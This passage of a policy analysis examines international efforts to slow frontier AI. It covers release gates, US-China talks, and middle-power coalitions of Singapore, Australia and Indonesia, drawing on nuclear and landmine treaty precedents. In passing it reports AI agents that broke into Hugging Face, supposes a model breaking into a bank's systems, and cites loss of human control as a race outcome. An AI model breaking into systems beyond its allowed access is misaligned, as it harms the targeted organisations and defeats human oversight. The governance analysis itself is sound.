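The G20 includes Australia, Indonesia, the United States and China, which gives the compact a wider reach than the Call. Singapore is not a member but has often attended as a guest of the country holding the presidency. The group works by consensus, so any member can insist on weaker wording. Indonesia could use this to ask for guaranteed access to tested models, while the United States or China could use it to remove the waiting period.

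### How the texts measure up

The table compares the initiatives with the working parts an agreement to slow AI would need.

| Initiative | Limit on development | Release gate | Verification | Inducement | Enforcement | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Thresholds discussed but not set | None | None | Little | None | Consensus |
| UN panel and dialogue | None | None | Scientific reports, no inspections | Shared expertise | None | No power to make AI rules |
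| ASEAN guide | None | None | None | Advice | None | Consensus |
| Call for Control | A meeting when a model crosses a threshold | Testing requested | An institution to explore | Access to evaluators | None | None |
| Paris declaration | Shutdown mechanisms without a threshold | Independent evaluation, no waiting period | Shared results and whistleblower channels | Shared testing tools | Left to national law | None |
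| WAICO | None announced | None announced | None announced | Access to AI | None announced | None announced |
| Pax Silica | None | None | None | Investment and supplies | None | None for AI safety |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | None | Independent checks, no waiting period | Checks and incident reports | Help with testing | None proposed | G20 consensus |

The agreements contain almost no enforcement provisions. The signatories of the Call, for example, have not agreed to do anything about a government that ignores it. The agreements also offer benefits without requiring restraint. Indonesia can get help from WAICO, and Australia can get investment through Pax Silica, without delaying any models. A government designing an agreement to slow AI would make some of these benefits depend on registering chips or enforcing a testing rule.

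Governments could build a modest release gate from these texts, taking mandatory testing from the Call, the companies' promise to follow national standards from Paris, and common test methods from the measurement network. In ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, members describe that network as a forum for technical expertise. Governments would still have to agree on which models to test, how long developers must wait and what happens to a developer that doesn't wait.

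The agreements are much further from limiting training. Nobody has set numbers for the thresholds in the Call, and the companies control the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris declaration. Only the Seoul commitments describe a level of risk at which a developer would have to stop, and each company set that level for itself.

### What the split prevents

| Initiative | Singapore | Australia | Indonesia |
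|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| ASEAN guide, 2024 | ASEAN member | Not in ASEAN | ASEAN member |
| Measurement network, 2024 | Member | Member | Not a member |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Can take part | Can take part | Can take part |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | Signed | Signed | In talks |
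| WAICO, July 2026 | Not named as a signatory | Not named as a signatory | Signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign at launch |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Not signed by 10 November | Not signed by 10 November | Not signed by 10 November |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Not in the G20 | G20 member | G20 member |

The texts are too weak to divide the countries very much, even if the countries appear to fall into an American camp and a Chinese one. A government can both join WAICO and sign the Call, as Kazakhstan and South Africa have done. Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States could make some choices more expensive, but it does not forbid Indonesia to support safety testing.

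The split would also do little harm to a requirement that models be tested before release. Singapore and Australia could require tests before a developer sold a model in their markets, whatever Indonesia did, and Indonesia could later accept the results under its own law. Indonesia would miss the confidential parts of reports that institutes share only with partners, and its languages might get less attention. But it could negotiate access without joining every initiative Singapore has joined.

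Limits on training are more vulnerable. If Singapore banned training runs above a certain size and Indonesia did not, a developer could move across the strait to Batam. This would undermine a strict limit much more than a loose one, at least until companies build more data centres on Batam. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 4 megawatts, which would fit in the island's existing data centres. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period needs 40 megawatts, which could take up most of their present capacity, and other customers already use much of that.

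Location checks cannot reliably distinguish a chip in Singapore from one on Batam, and an inspector with authority in only one country could not inspect sites in the other. The two countries might also not share incident reports. If a model running on Batam broke into a bank's systems in Singapore, the Call would not oblige Indonesia to share what it knew.

Singapore and Indonesia could deal with much of this between themselves. They could register large clusters the same way, tell each other when they refuse a training run, and agree not to host a run the other has refused. Neither would have to leave WAICO or Pax Silica. Indonesia would probably want something in return, because Batam earns money from the data centres Singapore has no room for.

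## Whether the United States and China must join first

If Singapore and Indonesia agreed not to host certain training runs, the largest runs would continue in the United States and China. A limit on those runs would eventually need both governments, but people who want an agreement disagree about whether the two must join first. Some want the United States and China to make a deal that others can join. Others want middle powers, which have diplomatic or economic weight but don't lead in frontier AI, to start without them and bring them in later. Still others want everyone to negotiate together.

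### The two leaders first

The case for starting with the United States and China is that they have nearly all the frontier developers. Two governments can also reach an agreement in weeks, while 190 might take years. Lifland follows this order when he suggests that the United States pause its research and then negotiate with China. The MIRI draft also starts with the two governments, which are at first the only members of its council.

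The best precedent is the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. That June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In July, American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow and took about ten days to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 countries signed it within months, including Australia and Indonesia.

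Those ten days followed five years of talks, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Still, the treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public.

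On AI, the United States and China have got about as far as the communications line.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. They also planned a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

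*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use that name. But the Chinese State Council's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout, though the two texts are otherwise almost identical.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still not publicly known by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

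Even so, the channel could be valuable. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese state bank instead, officials in Beijing might have taken the break-in for an American attack, and a quick message could have explained what had happened. The channel would make such an accident less dangerous, but it would not slow any company's AI development.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Common methods would be useful for a release gate, but the talks include no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

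Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent described a second result, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major" military operation should start without human involvement. The second, weaker version might allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets in a small attack. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*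 (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Its account of the meeting mentions neither guardrails nor a military rule.

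| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks (September) | "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Safety (November) | At least "minimum guardrails", undefined | Coordination on security risks, and AI under human control |
| Military use (November) | Humans involved, at least in major operations | Not mentioned |

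Xi's words about human control could cover a rule for militaries. But when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their summaries. That did not happen this time, which suggests that the Shenzhen understanding is looser than Bessent made it sound.

On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States would oppose regulation that stifled AI, though he thought the technology had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies disagree about what kind of regulation he meant. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses the Turkish for "globalist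 regulation". If Trump objected only to global rules, he could still accept a limit negotiated with Xi alone. Xi urged the APEC economies to use AI more widely.

These accounts describe no cap on training, no required wait before release and no inspection of data centres. The military understanding concerns how armies use AI, so companies could build models as fast as they liked without breaching it. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls.

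Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will take up some of their attention, because their trade truce expires on 10 January, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The main weakness of leaving the first move to the two leaders is that everyone else has to wait until both want to act.

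### Middle powers first

Several researchers think it is too dangerous for middle powers to wait for the United States and China. In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues argue that an unrestrained race to superintelligence could end in three ways: one superpower dominates everyone, a rival that is about to lose starts a war, or people lose control of the AI. A middle power would have no say in which of these happened. Even in the first case, it would have to hope that the winner respected its independence.

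A companion paper, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that these countries make their own agreement. Members would give up developing superintelligence and use trade restrictions to press others to do the same. As more countries joined, staying outside would become more expensive, until even a superpower preferred to join.

An earlier paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023), proposed that an international organisation certify each country's AI regulation. Member countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries specialised chips. In 2023 the import ban might have affected a limited range of products. Companies now use AI for tasks from design to accounting, so applying the ban to the United States would come close to a full trade embargo,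 which no middle power could afford.

Singapore, Australia and Indonesia would bring different things to such a coalition.

| | Singapore | Australia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.5% of the world economy | 1.5% | 1.2%, and 285 million people |
| Sites | 1.4 gigawatts of data centres | Over 1 gigawatt, with room for much more | A few hundred megawatts, some on Batam |
| Minerals | None | Lithium, copper and rare earths | Nickel and tin |
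| Ports | Servers pass through on their way to other countries | Little transit trade in servers | Little transit trade in servers |
| Diplomacy | Good relations with both leaders, and the Forum of Small States | An American ally in the G20 | A founding member of WAICO, and in the G20 |

Singapore, Australia and Indonesia have markets too small to make an AI developer delay a release, and few of their minerals go into chips. Chinese companies control about three-quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining, so Indonesia could hardly withhold nickel from China without shutting down much of its own industry.

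Sites and ports are more useful, though they affect the United States and China unequally. Data centres in the three countries have a combined capacity of roughly 3 gigawatts, while those in the United States drew an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2024. An American company that could not train a model in Sydney would train it in Texas. A Chinese company has fewer alternatives, because American export controls limit the chips it can buy at home. If Singapore closed its data centres to all large training runs, it would therefore slow Chinese developers more than American ones, and Beijing might think Singapore was taking sides even though the rule applied equally to both.

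Other middle powers have far more direct influence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. A coalition that included both countries could threaten the leading AI countries' future supply of chips. But ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off an essential part. Existing data centres would also keep running, so the leading countries could wait years for the coalition to break up.

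Singapore, Australia and Indonesia may contribute most through diplomacy. Together they have access to Washington, Beijing and much of the developing world, but none of them has access to all three on its own.

### Nuclear-free zones and the landmine ban

Singapore, Australia and Indonesia have all joined agreements against nuclear weapons that the nuclear powers were slow to accept. Australia led the effort behind the Treaty of Rarotonga, signed in 1985, which made the South Pacific a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Ten countries in Southeast Asia, including Indonesia and Singapore, signed the similar Treaty of Bangkok in 1995. Both treaties bar their members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons and from letting anyone station them on their territory.

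The parties have kept those promises. They had already given up making nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the main new restraint was the ban on stationing other countries' weapons. Both treaties let each member decide whether to admit visiting foreign ships and aircraft. Australia admits American bombers and accepts that the United States will not disclose whether they carry nuclear weapons.

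The nuclear powers can join through protocols, which are separate documents attached to each treaty. Under the South Pacific protocols, they agree not to test nuclear weapons in the zone or use them against its members. The Soviet Union and China, which did not test there, had accepted by the end of the 1980s. France kept testing there for years after the treaty took effect. It paused in 1992, resumed in 1995 despite protests across the region, and finished in January 1996. Two months later, France, Britain and the United States signed the protocols, but the US Senate has never approved ratification.

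The nuclear powers have been even slower to accept the Southeast Asian zone. In 2012 ASEAN and the five powers abandoned a planned signing because some of the five wanted reservations, and by late 2025 none of the five had signed. One obstacle is that the zone covers large areas of sea, including disputed waters where the powers' navies sail.

Southeast Asian countries could create a similar zone for AI by agreeing to ban training above a certain size on their territory. If Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia all joined, a developer that Singapore turned away could not move to Batam or Johor. The ban would also need to cover foreign customers who rent chips over the internet. If each member decided that for itself, as members of the nuclear zones do with visiting ships, the easiest way around the limit would stay open. The zone would not restrict training in California or Hangzhou, and France's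 record suggests that a leading state may accept such a rule only once it no longer needs the banned activity.

The landmine ban had more influence on countries outside it. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a treaty against anti-personnel mines. They negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could have blocked it. The United States joined the final talks and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other governments refused, and 122 countries signed without the United States in December 1997. China, Russia and India also stayed out.

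Parties have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 9 a day in 2013. The treaty does not explain all of that fall, because some of it came from wars ending and from money for clearing mines.

Australia joined the treaty at the start and Indonesia ratified it in 2007. Singapore never joined, but it has banned exports of the mines indefinitely since 1998. Norway's state pension fund excluded the Singaporean manufacturer ST Engineering from its investments in 2002 because of its mines, and in 2015 the company said that it no longer made them. Investors and customers can therefore put pressure on a company whose government has not joined a treaty. An AI developer about to sell shares might be open to similar pressure.

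The treaty weakened when a powerful non-party threatened some of its members. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and casualties worldwide had risen to about 17 a day by 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack. By then the United States had agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty.

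Banning anti-personnel mines was much easier than banning frontier AI would be, because major armies can fight without mines. The US and Chinese governments both regard AI as central to their economic and military strength. A middle-power treaty might embarrass a company into delaying a release by a month, but it is very unlikely to make either government give up a lead.

### What a coalition could prepare

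Critics of a middle-power agreement object that a coalition without the United States and China would slow only its own members. This is true of a rule that keeps new models out of members' markets, since their banks and hospitals would have to wait for models that American and Chinese ones could already use. The objection matters less for a ban on hosting frontier training, which would cost Singapore, Australia and Indonesia only some foreign business.

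A better reply is that a coalition can prepare an agreement before the leaders want one. Nuclear testing again provides a precedent. In 1976, 20 years before a full test ban, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of seismologists, who would work out how countries could jointly detect underground tests. The group developed common ways to exchange data and ran three large international trials of its system. When serious negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, the negotiators already knew that much of the monitoring would work.

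In February 1996 Australia presented a complete model text for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to show that the remaining disagreements could be resolved. India blocked the final version in Geneva that August, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

Middle powers could do similar work on AI now. Singapore could offer part of one of its new data centres for a trial inspection, in which one team hides a training run and another tries to find it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use only a small part of such a site, so the exercise would be realistic. Australia's institute could help train the inspectors, and officials from all three countries could practise on a shared register of chips. They could also draft the difficult clauses, such as how inspectors would protect a company's secrets.

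The work would be wasted if the leaders never wanted an agreement, but that loss would be small compared with the harm from a failed negotiation in a crisis. A greater risk is that China, which is not in the measurement network, would distrust methods developed without it. Indonesia could ask WAICO to invite Chinese experts to the trials. Beijing would find it easier to accept an inspection method that its own engineers had already tried to defeat.

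### Everyone at once

Supporters of a single negotiation argue that countries are more likely to keep rules they helped write. If Indonesia took part from the beginning, the agreement would be harder to dismiss as American, and there would be fewer places to run forbidden training or publish a forbidden open-weight model.

Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact comes closest to this approach, although the G20 leaves out much of the world. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations in Washington, Beijing and Brussels, and that he will have to persuade a US government that has asked the G20 not to govern AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

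A wide negotiation also takes time. The talks on the comprehensive test ban lasted more than two and a half years, even though the monitoring was already largely designed. If efficiency improves at the rate of Epoch AI's best guess, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP proposed at the start of talks of that length would have to fall to about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the end to restrain equally capable models.

Countries have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. By late 2025 nine of them, including the United States and China, had not. Even so, only North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon this century. The treaty's organisation had built most of its monitoring network before the treaty took effect, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. Australia hosts more than 20 of the network's facilities.

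An AI treaty could use this experience by bringing different duties into force at different times. Chip registers, shared tests and a ban on hosting frontier training could begin once ten countries had ratified. Limits on domestic training would apply only after both the United States and China had accepted them. Those two countries could negotiate the limits between themselves, while the other members decided in advance what access to tested models they would want in return for joining.

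Singapore, Australia and Indonesia could start such a treaty without waiting for Miami, and neither the American nor the Chinese leader could delay the registers by refusing to sign. But the hosting ban would begin before the United States or China had accepted any limits, and it would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones. To avoid an early quarrel with Beijing, the members might begin with the registers and tests and leave the ban until the two leaders had agreed to limits of their own.
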